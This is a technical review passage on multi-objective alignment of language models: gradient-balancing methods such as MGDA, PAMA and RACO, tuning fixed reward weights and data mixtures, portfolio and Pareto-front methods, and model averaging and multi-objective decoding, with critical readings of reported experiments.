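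Training can also stop at a point that is not Pareto optimal. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two parameters and two losses that both reach zero at the same point. One loss is a gentle bowl around that point. The other is zero everywhere on a circle through it and rises steeply on either side. MGDA quickly reaches the circle, where the steep loss has almost no gradient left. The shortest mixture of the two gradients then consists almost entirely of that tiny gradient, so training stalls, even though moving around the circle would reduce the bowl-shaped loss without increasing the steep one. Equal fixed weights reached the shared optimum in 1,201 steps.

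Their own variant took 265 steps. It divides each gradient by its current loss before computing the coefficients, which gives more weight to objectives that seem far from finished. This fixes the stall, but it doesn't help with A and B, where improving one objective always harms the other.

The stalling problem could be common in RL. GRPO provides no gradient when all the responses to a prompt score the same. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens more often for some tasks than for others, and that methods for conflicting gradients do not account for it. If all the maths problems in a batch were unsolvable, the maths gradient would be zero. MGDA would then put all the weight on maths, and the model would learn nothing from the coding prompts in the batch either.

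### PAMA's shortcut

Computing and comparing a gradient for each objective is expensive in a model with billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this with an algorithm called PAMA, which compares advantages instead. For a single token, the gradient of objective i is its advantage Aᵢ times a vector v that is the same for every objective. The length of a mixture is therefore

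|c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + …| · |v|

PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, so the shortest mixture puts all the weight on the smallest advantage. If a response has an advantage of 2 on harmlessness and 0.5 on length, PAMA uses 0.5. If the advantages are 2 and −1, it uses 0. PAMA therefore reinforces a response only if it is better than expected on every objective.

He and Maghsudi estimate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, this reduces about 10¹² operations to 10. Those counts cover only choosing the coefficients, and training still requires generating responses and computing an update. The shortcut also changes the problem, because the gradients of two objectives over a whole batch usually point in different directions, and PAMA minimises an upper bound on the length of their mixture instead of the length itself. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point.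 If A and B are the only possible responses, each is worse than average on one reward, so PAMA would never change the policy.

The experiments compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an earlier approximation to MGDA.

| Model | Reward | Fixed weights | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Positive sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2 | Length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
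| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | Harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 | Length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA was better than the baselines at writing film reviews that were both positive and long, two aims that hardly conflict. He and Maghsudi ran that experiment with eight random seeds but used one seed for LLaMA-2, where the goal was to make responses harmless and as long as possible. PAMA's responses were the most harmless of the three models', but they had the lowest length reward, equivalent to about 440 characters per response against 750 for fixed weights. The paper describes this as a consistent advantage over the baselines, but none of the three models dominates another.

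Lu and colleagues also tested PAMA on their maths problems, where its accuracy was between 34% and 38%, compared with at least 75% for every set of fixed weights. Its answers averaged more than 1,900 tokens against a limit of 2,048, so the model probably ran out of space on many problems. PAMA's code was not public, so Lu and colleagues wrote their own version, and it is unclear whether the method or the reimplementation caused the poor results.

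### Keeping the developer's weights

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, RACO, starts from the developer's weights and corrects each update to protect whichever objective would do worst. RACO needs no reward models because it uses DPO on a separate set of preference pairs for each objective.

RACO first forms the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. It then looks for the best correction of limited size, which leads to the update

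g₀ + c · |g₀| · G/|G|, where G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

The number c, between 0 and 1, limits the correction to a fraction of g₀'s length. RACO first chooses coefficients p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1 and make the smallest gain as large as possible. An earlier method, CAGrad, uses these coefficients unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad often put most of the correction on the objective the developer cared about less, so they cap each coefficient at the developer's weight for that objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, and the less important objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

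The table applies each rule to the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1). RACO uses equal weights and c = 0.4, one of the values from the experiments.

| Rule | Update | Change in first objective | Change in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 3.5 |
| Gradient-based weights, after one update | (−1.84, 0.71) | −1.84 | 6.24 |
| RACO | (−0.55, 0.5) | −0.55 | 2.16 |
| Gradient surgery | (0.05, 0.65) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
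| MGDA | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

RACO reduces the harm to the first objective by almost half, but removing it entirely would take a c of about 0.9. In exchange, RACO constrains where training stops much better than MGDA does. Chen and colleagues prove that any point it converges to is stationary for the developer's weighted loss as well as Pareto stationary. The weights therefore still matter, but the developer has to choose them, and RACO can converge only to points where ordinary training on the same weighted loss could also converge. Any advantage over ordinary training must come from taking a better path or reaching a different one of those points.

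The tests of RACO used Reddit summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. Annotators preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs, so the two objectives conflicted in those pairs. With Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO reached a better Pareto front over five sets of weights than both a weighted sum of the DPO losses and AMoPO, another method based on DPO. Those two methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

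RACO seems to have been better at learning what the objectives had in common, which is useful, but the pairs where they conflicted still required a choice. Each objective was measured by the winner's share of the probability that the model gave to the two summaries in a pair. When the objectives have opposite winners, the two shares always add up to 1. Any improvement in their total must therefore come from the other pairs, where the shorter summary was also the better one.

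Chen and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families to be helpful and harmless, then had GPT-5.1 compare their responses, prioritizing harmlessness. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time in each of its eight comparisons with the two other methods. With equal weights, it won more than half the time in five of the eight. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained with RACO tended to be slightly less harmless than those trained with the other methods, but much more helpful.

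RACO is meant to handle fixed weights better, but it has a setting of its own, c, that also had to be tuned for different models. After trying several values, Chen and colleagues used c = 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models.

### The case for tuning fixed weights

Older work on multi-task learning raises a serious objection to all these methods. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared MGDA, gradient surgery and three other adaptive methods with fixed weights. They trained small networks to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. For the fixed weights, they tried six learning rates at each of nine shares, 54 models in all, and they also tuned the learning rate for the adaptive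 methods.

Every adaptive method produced results on the same Pareto front as the fixed weights. In most runs, the adaptive weights barely changed, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights, except that nobody had chosen the values. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had 610,000 training examples compared with 41 million for French, one fixed mixture beat all the adaptive methods on both languages. Fixed weights also did better than adaptive ones on a street-scene dataset and about as well on a celebrity-face dataset.

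Earlier papers may have reported gains from changing the weights because their researchers had not tuned the fixed weights enough. On a dataset of celebrity faces, published error rates for fixed weights ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, a wider gap than the improvement most papers claim for a new method. Repeating a run with new random seeds does not reveal poor tuning. In translation experiments, trying only three learning rates made the best result vary six to seven times as much as changing the seed did.

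The extra computation MGDA requires could also have gone into a bigger model. Training ran at 4.81 steps per second with MGDA and 11.52 with fixed weights. A network with four times as many layers ran at 5.48 steps per second with fixed weights, and it improved the whole Pareto front.

Known exceptions include the linear networks in which Hu, Xian and colleagues found trade-offs that no fixed weights could reach. Xin and colleagues also studied only supervised learning, and they leave open whether the result holds for RL. It might not, partly because their translation models trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas Lu and colleagues' runs reached their best results after about 60 to 70. In a short run, it matters more which objective training emphasises first, and a fixed weight can't be adjusted once its objective has levelled off. Lu and colleagues' weights also changed a good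 deal, unlike most of those in the translation runs.

### Has anyone repeated the test on language models?

Chen and colleagues' comparison is the closest match, but only a partial one. Their plain weighted sum is RACO without the correction, and they ran both with the same five sets of weights. RACO did better, but the comparison used DPO on fixed pairs of responses, not RL. They tuned c for RACO but do not report a learning-rate search for the weighted sum like the one in the translation study.

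The other comparisons tried fewer sets of fixed weights. Lu and colleagues tried three, and *SAW* tried only equal weights. So did Vári-Kakas and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2-2b with DPO on four objectives, including helpfulness and truthfulness. Their method was the only one to improve significantly on the starting model's overall quality, but its net win rate (wins minus losses) on the individual objectives was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than that of equal weights. Xin and colleagues searched over both the weights and the learning rate for the fixed baseline, but none of these studies did. Lu and colleagues' two sets of results suggest that this search matters, because the training settings changed the length of answers under fixed weights by almost 200 tokens.

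The costs are easier to compare.

| Method | Extra work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *SAW* | Average and standard deviation of each reward | 1–3% more time per step |
| Gradient-based weights, two rewards | A separate gradient for each reward | 159–189% more time per step |
| MGDA, two translation tasks | A separate gradient for each task | 2.4 times as long per step |
| Trying nine fixed mixtures | A full run for each mixture | Nine times one run |

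In the *SAW* experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model, one step took 344 seconds with gradient-based weights, compared with 119 for plain GRPO and 122 with *SAW*. In Lu and colleagues' own experiments, an average run with gradient-based weights took 24 hours on eight H200 chips, while a run with the hypervolume multiplier took 14. With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached its front in 12% fewer steps than fixed weights, not nearly enough to make up for the slower steps.

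A run with gradient-based weights therefore takes about as much compute as three runs with fixed weights. It could still save compute for a developer who would otherwise try ten sets of weights, but it produces only one trade-off, which the developer has little control over. Three runs with fixed weights show how the objectives trade off. *SAW* requires so little compute that a developer can add it to a run and see whether it helps. A fair test of the other methods would give fixed weights the same compute budget. Xin and colleagues say their own grid search takes too much compute to be practical, and they recommend looking for more efficient ways to search among fixed weights.

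## Searching for weights and data mixtures

To search among fixed weights, the developer proposes a set of weights or task shares, trains a model with it (or estimates how such a model would turn out), and scores the result. The developer then uses the scores so far to choose the next proposal.

Trying every combination is rarely possible. With five objectives and five candidate weights for each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 settings. Lu and colleagues' runs with the hypervolume multiplier took 14 hours each on eight chips. At that rate, testing every setting one after another would take about five years. Some of these settings are duplicates, because doubling every weight leaves the ratios unchanged. Task shares have to add up to 100%, but there are still 3,876 ways to divide a dataset among five tasks in steps of 5%, even if every task gets at least 5%. Practical search methods therefore use fewer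 runs or runs that need less compute.

### Predicting the loss of a mixture

A common shortcut, according to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), is to test a sample of mixtures, usually on small models, and fit a formula that predicts the score of the others. Li, Liu and Xing do this for SFT in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, but they shrink the dataset instead of the model. Their formula predicts the loss on held-out examples from domain i, such as maths:

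Lᵢ = Cᵢ · (Nᵢ + kᵢ · (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here N is the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ is the number from domain i. Data from other domains can help too, so the term with kᵢ and αᵢ converts it into an equivalent number of tokens from domain i. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain no matter how much data the developer added, and βᵢ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

Fitting the formula for instruction following, maths and code takes 13 training runs. The first run uses 660,000 tokens from each domain. Each of the other 12 changes the amount from one domain to a third, half, double or triple that number. The 13 datasets together contain about 29 million tokens, whereas trying 21 mixtures of 200 million tokens each would take 4.2 billion.

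A standard numerical solver then finds the shares that minimise the sum of the predicted losses. The sum is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Each domain's gains diminish as its share grows, so the method tends not to leave any domain with too little data. The solution is roughly two-fifths instruction following, a quarter maths and a third code for a budget of 20 million tokens, using the constants that Li, Liu and Xing published for Llama-3.2-3B.

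By the same formula, however, equal shares would raise the total loss by less than 0.1%. The constants also imply almost no transfer between domains, with 1.32 million tokens of maths and code worth only about 340 tokens of instruction data. The 13 runs could not have shown how transfer grows with more data, because the amount from the other domains stays fixed while one domain's data varies. As a result, kᵢ and αᵢ affect the fit only through a single combined number.

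### How the fitted mixtures performed

Li, Liu and Xing compared their mixtures with a grid of 21 others, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. They measured perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss. On average, the fitted mixture's perplexity was 0.66% higher than the best grid mixture's. If the loss varies as little between mixtures as the formula predicts, many other mixtures would also be close to the best.

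A harder test used Tülu 3's SFT data, about half of which is maths, and treated six skills as domains. It compared the fitted mixture with the original proportions and with equal shares. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks and the individual scores for three of them.

| Model | Mixture | Average | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 50.1 | 54.5 | 65.3 | 47.0 |
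| Llama-3.1-8B | Equal tokens | 49.1 | 51.9 | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fitted | 50.4 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 61.1 | 65.3 | 86.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Equal tokens | 63.6 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Fitted | 63.8 | 51.2 | 80.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 64.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Equal tokens | 67.6 | 61.2 | 89.8 | 61.6 |
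| Qwen2.5-32B | Fitted | 68.0 | 61.3 | 90.8 | 60.5 |

The fitted mixture had the highest average on both Llama models. On Qwen, giving each domain the same number of examples did slightly better, at 68.5. The fitted mixture's lead over the original on the Llama models comes entirely from coding. Without HumanEval, its average would be about one point lower than the original's on each.

The fall in IFEval scores is more worrying because the fitted mixture contained more data on exact instructions than the original. Li, Liu and Xing had too few such examples to fill the larger share, so they repeated some, and they suspect that the models overfitted. On the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity on held-out examples of exact instructions improved from 2.17 to 2.06 while IFEval fell by 14 points, so minimising loss would have favoured this change. On another collection, Orca, the loss did not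 track benchmark scores at all, and every mixture did about equally well.

### From small models to large ones

Other methods save compute by searching on small models. RegMix trains hundreds of them on different mixtures and fits a regression to the results, as *FastMix* (2026) describes. CLIMB trains fewer because it narrows the search as it goes. Both methods help only if a mixture that works on a small model also works on the large one.

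*MergeMix* reported success, but its larger model was only twice the size of the smaller. The best mixture can change over a wider range of model sizes. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more knowledge data and less maths and code. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models also get too little training to give accurate results when a search optimises difficult skills such as maths and code together.

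Poorly chosen training settings can also mislead the search. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) criticises the usual practice of training every small model with the same settings, regardless of its data mixture. Small runs predicted the results of large ones much better when they used a very low learning rate. Most of this evidence concerns pre-training or mid-training. Post-training is more complicated because each model starts with different abilities.

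*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* studied post-training itself, in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found that nearly optimal ranges transfer better than exact optima. This result is weaker than it sounds because the ranges were wide. With a tolerance of 10%, they covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks, and ranges that wide overlap even if the two models have little in common. The tolerance is also generous, since a model that could have solved 80% of problems might solve only 72% and still count as nearly optimal.

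### Task shares in reinforcement learning

The loss formula describes learning from demonstrations, which RL does not use. Studies of RL data mixtures have mostly compared a few recipes instead of fitting a formula.

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 107-million-parameter model on synthetic puzzles about people and objects, so they knew exactly what its pre-training data contained. They then compared 15 ways of spreading 220,000 RL tasks over two kinds of difficulty, longer chains of reasoning and more distractions. Covering both worked better than covering either alone, and an even mixture worked better than training in stages from easy to hard.

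On three of the four puzzle types, the model also improved at difficulty levels that RL had not covered. On abductive puzzles, which require working backwards to a hidden event, it often did worse at those levels than before RL. But Zhu and colleagues fixed the shares of the four types by hand, from 64% for deductive puzzles down to 4.5% each for two others, so they did not test how to divide training between types.

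*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) combined maths prompts with open-ended chat. Training on both together kept the gains in maths and most of the gains in chat, whereas Cai and colleagues found that the two kinds of task interfered with each other. Training on maths first and then chat gave the 4-billion-parameter model its best maths score of any RL run, 83.2% on MATH500, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

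Developers can also use rules to propose each domain's share of training. In *Vero* (2026), a short trial run on visual reasoning measures the model's accuracy and the length of its reasoning in each domain. One rule gives more training to domains with low accuracy, and another gives more to domains with long reasoning. The largest share is set at 1.6 times the smallest.

The mixture a model trains on may differ from the one its developer chose. Some tasks produce short answers that a program can check quickly, so their responses finish first and fill up the batch. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a run in which function calling at first made up 20.5% of completed responses instead of the intended 10%, and logic made up 5.7% instead of 15%. Its developers corrected this by sampling more prompts from whichever domains had fallen behind. Without such a correction, developers comparing mixtures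 would attribute a model's results to the mixture they chose, when the model had trained on a different one.

### Choosing weights that spread out the trade-offs

A developer sometimes wants to compare several models spread along the Pareto front before choosing one. Evenly spaced weights can waste most of the runs. In the earlier example with responses A and B and β = 0.1, five evenly spaced weights yield only about three different policies.

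SURF, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, corrects the spacing by measuring distance along the front. It first trains a policy for a while at each of several evenly spaced weights and scores all of them on both objectives. It then estimates how far along the front each policy is by adding up the straight-line distances between neighbouring points. SURF fits a smooth curve through these estimates and uses it to look up the weights that should put the policies a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way along. Each policy then continues training with its new weight, and the cycle repeats.

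In the example, the second of the five policies should give A 25% of the time, which requires a weight of 0.445. If straight lines connect the estimates and distance depends only on the two average rewards, the weight moves from 0.25 to 0.37, then 0.43, then 0.44 over three rounds, and A's share rises from 0.7% to 7%, then 18%, then 24%. Real scores are noisy, so SURF moves only part of the way towards each new estimate.

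Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated positions shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between policies. The proof assumes that the front is smooth and that the weights can reach every point on it. SURF works only with two objectives, because with three the front is a surface, which has no single distance along it.

In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, each method produced six policies with the same amount of training. SURF reduced the ratio of the largest gap between neighbouring policies to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9. However, that ratio depends on just two gaps, and its standard deviation across ten batches of test prompts was 5.35 under SURF. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average gives better evidence because it uses all the gaps. It fell from 0.65 to 0.30, with standard deviations across batches of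 0.12 and 0.17. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, a difference smaller than the noise. The variation across batches does not show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again.

### How few policies are enough

A provider with many users may care less about even spacing than about having a good policy for each user's weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, work out how few policies can serve every possible weighting within a stated error. They call a set of policies a portfolio if, for every weighting w, it contains some policy π with

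J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt(w) − δ

where J_w(π) is the policy's weighted score, including any KL penalty, and opt(w) is the best score any policy could achieve. The provider chooses the relative error ε and the absolute error δ.

In the example with A and B and no KL penalty, either the policy that always gives A or the one that always gives B is optimal for any weights, so these two policies are enough, with no error. The guarantee is limited, however, because both policies count as perfect at equal weights, even though neither gives an even mix of A and B to someone who wants one.

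Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weightings but trains policies for only a few of them. It can skip the rest because the best achievable score, opt(w), is a convex function of the weights. Suppose the best score is 1 when all the weight is on either reward. The best score at equal weights is then at most 1, so if an existing policy already scores 0.95 there, it is within 5% of the optimum and PALM doesn't need to train another. At the end, PALM removes policies whose weightings the others already cover.

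| Experiment | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies produced | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The savings were greatest with four rewards, where a full grid is least practical. The safety and assistant experiments used a method that steers the model during generation instead of training it. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. With two rewards and a relative error of up to 20%, the proven upper bound on the portfolio's size can exceed 500 policies. The guarantee also compares each policy with the best one the training method can produce, which may fall short of the true optimum.

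Kim and colleagues found that PALM's portfolios generally did better on their worst-served weighting than portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights, with some exceptions among the smallest portfolios. PALM had an advantage because it produced more policies than it kept, while the other methods kept all of theirs. A fairer comparison applied PALM's search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid of the same size. This version produced about as many policies as PALM on average and still generally did worse.

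One safety example used the question of whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on its two rewards gave almost the same answer as one with all the weight on the second reward. The weights found with PALM, 0.70 and 0.30, produced a distinct answer.

### Searching over rewards and parameters

A search can also change what the rewards measure. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used the language model Kimi K2 to write reward functions for school maths problems as short Python programs. Kimi K2 wrote ten candidates in each of five rounds. For each candidate, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B for 500 GRPO steps on the sum of that candidate and three fixed rewards for format and correctness. They then gave Kimi K2 the candidates' rankings before it wrote the next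 ten. The search took about 40 hours on one GPU.

With the three fixed rewards alone, the model solved 43.8% of the test problems. Adding the best new reward raised this to 64.9%, and adding five new rewards, one from each round, raised it to 66.0%. Three training runs with those five averaged 64.6%. The best single reward gave up to three points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues added the rewards without weights, so each reward's influence also depended on how many points Kimi K2 happened to give it.

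They ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 problems that they used for the final scores. Picking the best of 50 on a test of that size could inflate accuracy by a few points through luck, but not by 20. Their explanation for the gain is less well supported. They credit feeding back the rankings, because training with five rewards drawn at random from the 50 gave only 2.4% accuracy. But this was a single draw, and it included a reward that had already ruined training by itself, so the result shows the value of excluding bad rewards. To test the feedback, they would have needed 50 candidates written without it. The average candidate also improved only slightly between the first round and the last.

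Evolutionary search can balance objectives without weighting them. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) kept a population of 32 versions of Mistral-7B, each with its own small set of added parameters. Over 50 generations, they randomly changed these parameters and combined those of different versions. They scored every version on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and favoured versions that no other dominated and that had few close neighbours on the front. They also kept a separate archive of good versions from each region of the front.

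They repeated the search 30 times and gave every method the same 48 GPU-hours. On RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, the evolved models scored 75.5%, compared with 75.0% for the best gradient-based method. The difference in variety was larger. When they sorted prompts into 50 groups, the evolved models reached 60% accuracy on 82.5% of the groups, compared with 70.0%. But each gradient-based method produced only one model, while the evolutionary search produced more than 100, so training several models by gradient descent with different weights would have been a closer comparison. An evolutionary method that did use 32 sets of weights reached 76.9%.

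### What the search should maximise

Any search for a single best mixture needs one number to score each candidate. *MixAtlas* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, can use a weighted combination of benchmark scores. Li, Liu and Xing add up the losses on all domains with equal weights. In both cases, the developer still chooses weights that reflect priorities, but uses them in evaluation instead of training.

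How much each benchmark counts can change which mixture wins, and further search can't determine how much each should count. On Llama-3.1-70B, the fitted mixture beat Tülu 3's original one when all six benchmarks counted equally. The original would win if IFEval counted for more than about 30% of the total and the other five split the rest equally.

Weights on evaluation scores are still easier to reason about than task shares, because a developer can decide how much a skill matters without knowing how much data it needs. When Li, Liu and Xing set the score to count only medical questions, the fitted mixture was 68% general instructions and 32% medical data. A model trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 76.4% for one trained on medical data alone. Few developers would have guessed that they could replace two-thirds of the medical data with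 general instructions without lowering the score.

A long search can also overfit the score it optimizes. Suppose 21 mixtures all produce models that solve 60% of coding problems on average. On the 164 problems in HumanEval, the best of them would score about 67% by chance if their successes were independent. Testing the winner on new problems of the same kind would reveal this, but it takes a different benchmark to detect a mixture that merely taught the model the original benchmark's format. Guo and colleagues used 100 TruthfulQA questions to guide their search and then included them in the final test, but they also tested the evolved models on real user queries that the search had not used. On those queries, the models kept most of their advantage in variety, at 79.8% of prompt groups compared with 67.1%.

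## Covering the whole front so that the trade-off can be chosen later

A search for the best mixture requires someone to decide in advance how much each objective counts. Other methods postpone that decision until after training, so a developer or user can ask for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness and change the request without retraining. SURF and portfolios already offer a choice among a few trained policies. To cover the weightings in between, researchers average the parameters of several models, mix their output probabilities, or train one model that takes the weights as an input. The last approach has produced the best fronts for the least training so far, but the evidence comes almost entirely from small models with two or three style or safety rewards.

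### Averaging the parameters

Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups in 2023. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe the method. The developer trains one model on each reward and then averages their parameters according to the requested weights:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

The models must have the same architecture and start from the same parameters. Averaging them takes almost no computation and produces a single model the same size as each original.

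In the earlier example, a model has one parameter θ and gives response A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and B otherwise. With β = 0.1, training on the first reward alone leads to θ = 10, and on the second alone to θ = −10. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted average is θ = 2, which gives A 88% of the time and is exactly the best policy for those weights. Averaging works here because the log-odds of A over B are linear in θ. For the same reason, it works in a language model if training changes only a final linear layer.

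This guarantee does not hold for the other layers. Suppose the log-odds of A are the product of two parameters. One model has 2 and 5 and another has −2 and −5, so both have log-odds of 10 and give A almost every time. Averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, so the averaged model gives A only half the time. Attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, contain products of this kind. Shi and colleagues point out that reversing the signs of two matrices in such a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes its average with another model much worse. Such a mismatch is unlikely when the models start from the same parameters. However, Shi and colleagues also prove that, under a KL penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the best policy.

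Soups have sometimes come close to separate training runs. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama-2. Soups reached a hypervolume of 8.9 against 9.0 for separate runs on harmlessness and helpfulness, and 6.1 against 6.8 on humour and helpfulness. The comparison slightly favoured soups, which had eleven weightings to cover the front while the separate runs had five. In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues averaged models they had trained with DPO. The averaged models beat separate runs on GPT-2 (0.184 to 0.177) but did clearly worse on the larger Alpaca-7B (0.143 to 0.169).

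A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. For example, one model may be trained on 70% of the first reward and 30% of the second, and the other model on the reverse. Reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then correspond to merging three parts of the first model with one part of the second. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports that Bone Soups raised the hypervolume from 8.8 to 9.5 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and from 5.5 to 7.0 for humour and helpfulness.

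### Multiplying the probabilities

Mixing outputs has a firmer basis. For reward i alone, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

Raise each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiply them:

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ = π_ref(y)^(w₁+w₂) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · Z₂^w₂)

The weights add up to 1, so π_ref appears once. The constants Z₁ and Z₂ are the same for every response, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels them. The result is the best policy for the weighted reward. Two models, each trained on one reward, are therefore enough to find the best policy for any weighting, without the reward models or further training.

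Multiplying the two models' probabilities differs from picking one of the models at random. Suppose we add a response D that scores 0.7 on both rewards, and the reference model gives A, B and D equally often. With β = 0.1, each single-reward model gives D only about 5% of the time, so a random choice between them does too. Their product with equal weights gives D 79% of the time, because each model assigns D a much higher probability than it assigns the other model's most likely response.

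The derivation assumes that both models were trained with the same reference model and the same β. If the first model's β was half as large, its reward counts twice as much in the product. With no penalty (β = 0), as in many recent recipes, the method can fail completely. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses, which score (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) on the two rewards. Without the penalty, one model always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. Neither model shows that (0.5, 0.5) is a better compromise than (0, 0), so no way of combining them can reliably find it.

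Nobody can compute the product over every possible response, so Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding approximates it by choosing, at each step, the token with the highest value of π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂. The exact calculation would also include how far the models agree about what follows each token. Because the approximation leaves this out, it can start a sentence that the two models would finish in incompatible ways.

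On Reddit summaries with Llama-2 7B, multi-objective decoding generally reached a better front than either soups or a separate run for each weighting. On an assistant task, it beat soups for every pair of rewards but did worse than separate runs when balancing harmlessness against humour. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than soups achieved.

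### When the single-reward models fall short

Real training stops before it reaches the best policy. In the example with only A and B, suppose the first model stopped when its log-odds of A were 5 instead of 10. This has the same effect on the product as halving that model's weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the product has log-odds of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it gives A 27% of the time instead of 88%.

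Shi and colleagues prove that if no response's log-probability is off by more than L, the mixture falls short of the best achievable value by at most 2 · exp(C) · L, where C limits how far the models are from the reference. The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example, C is about 4.3, so L is multiplied by about 150. L must also cover the response with the largest error, and small errors on each token can add up over a long response.

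Their most demanding test combined a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and the other on general feedback. The derivation does not strictly cover this case, because the models had different reference models and the coding model was trained with SFT. The table gives scores as percentages, and lower is better for toxicity.

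| Model or weights (code, safety, feedback) | Coding | General reasoning | School maths | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Feedback model | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 |

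Every mixture beat all three models on general reasoning. With equal weights, though, the mixture scored lower on coding than the weakest of the three. Perhaps each model would have written a different program, and choosing tokens that suited all three produced code that none of them would have written. When the code model's weight was raised to 0.75, the mixture outscored the code model itself on coding. Someone still had to search for that weight, but each trial required only an evaluation, not a training run.

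### Learning the mixing weights

Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, presented at ICML, uses the same product but can also find the weights itself. It aims to make the worst-served objective as well served as possible. The best weights for this purpose minimise the average over prompts of

log Z(x, w), where Z(x, w) = Σ_y π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · …

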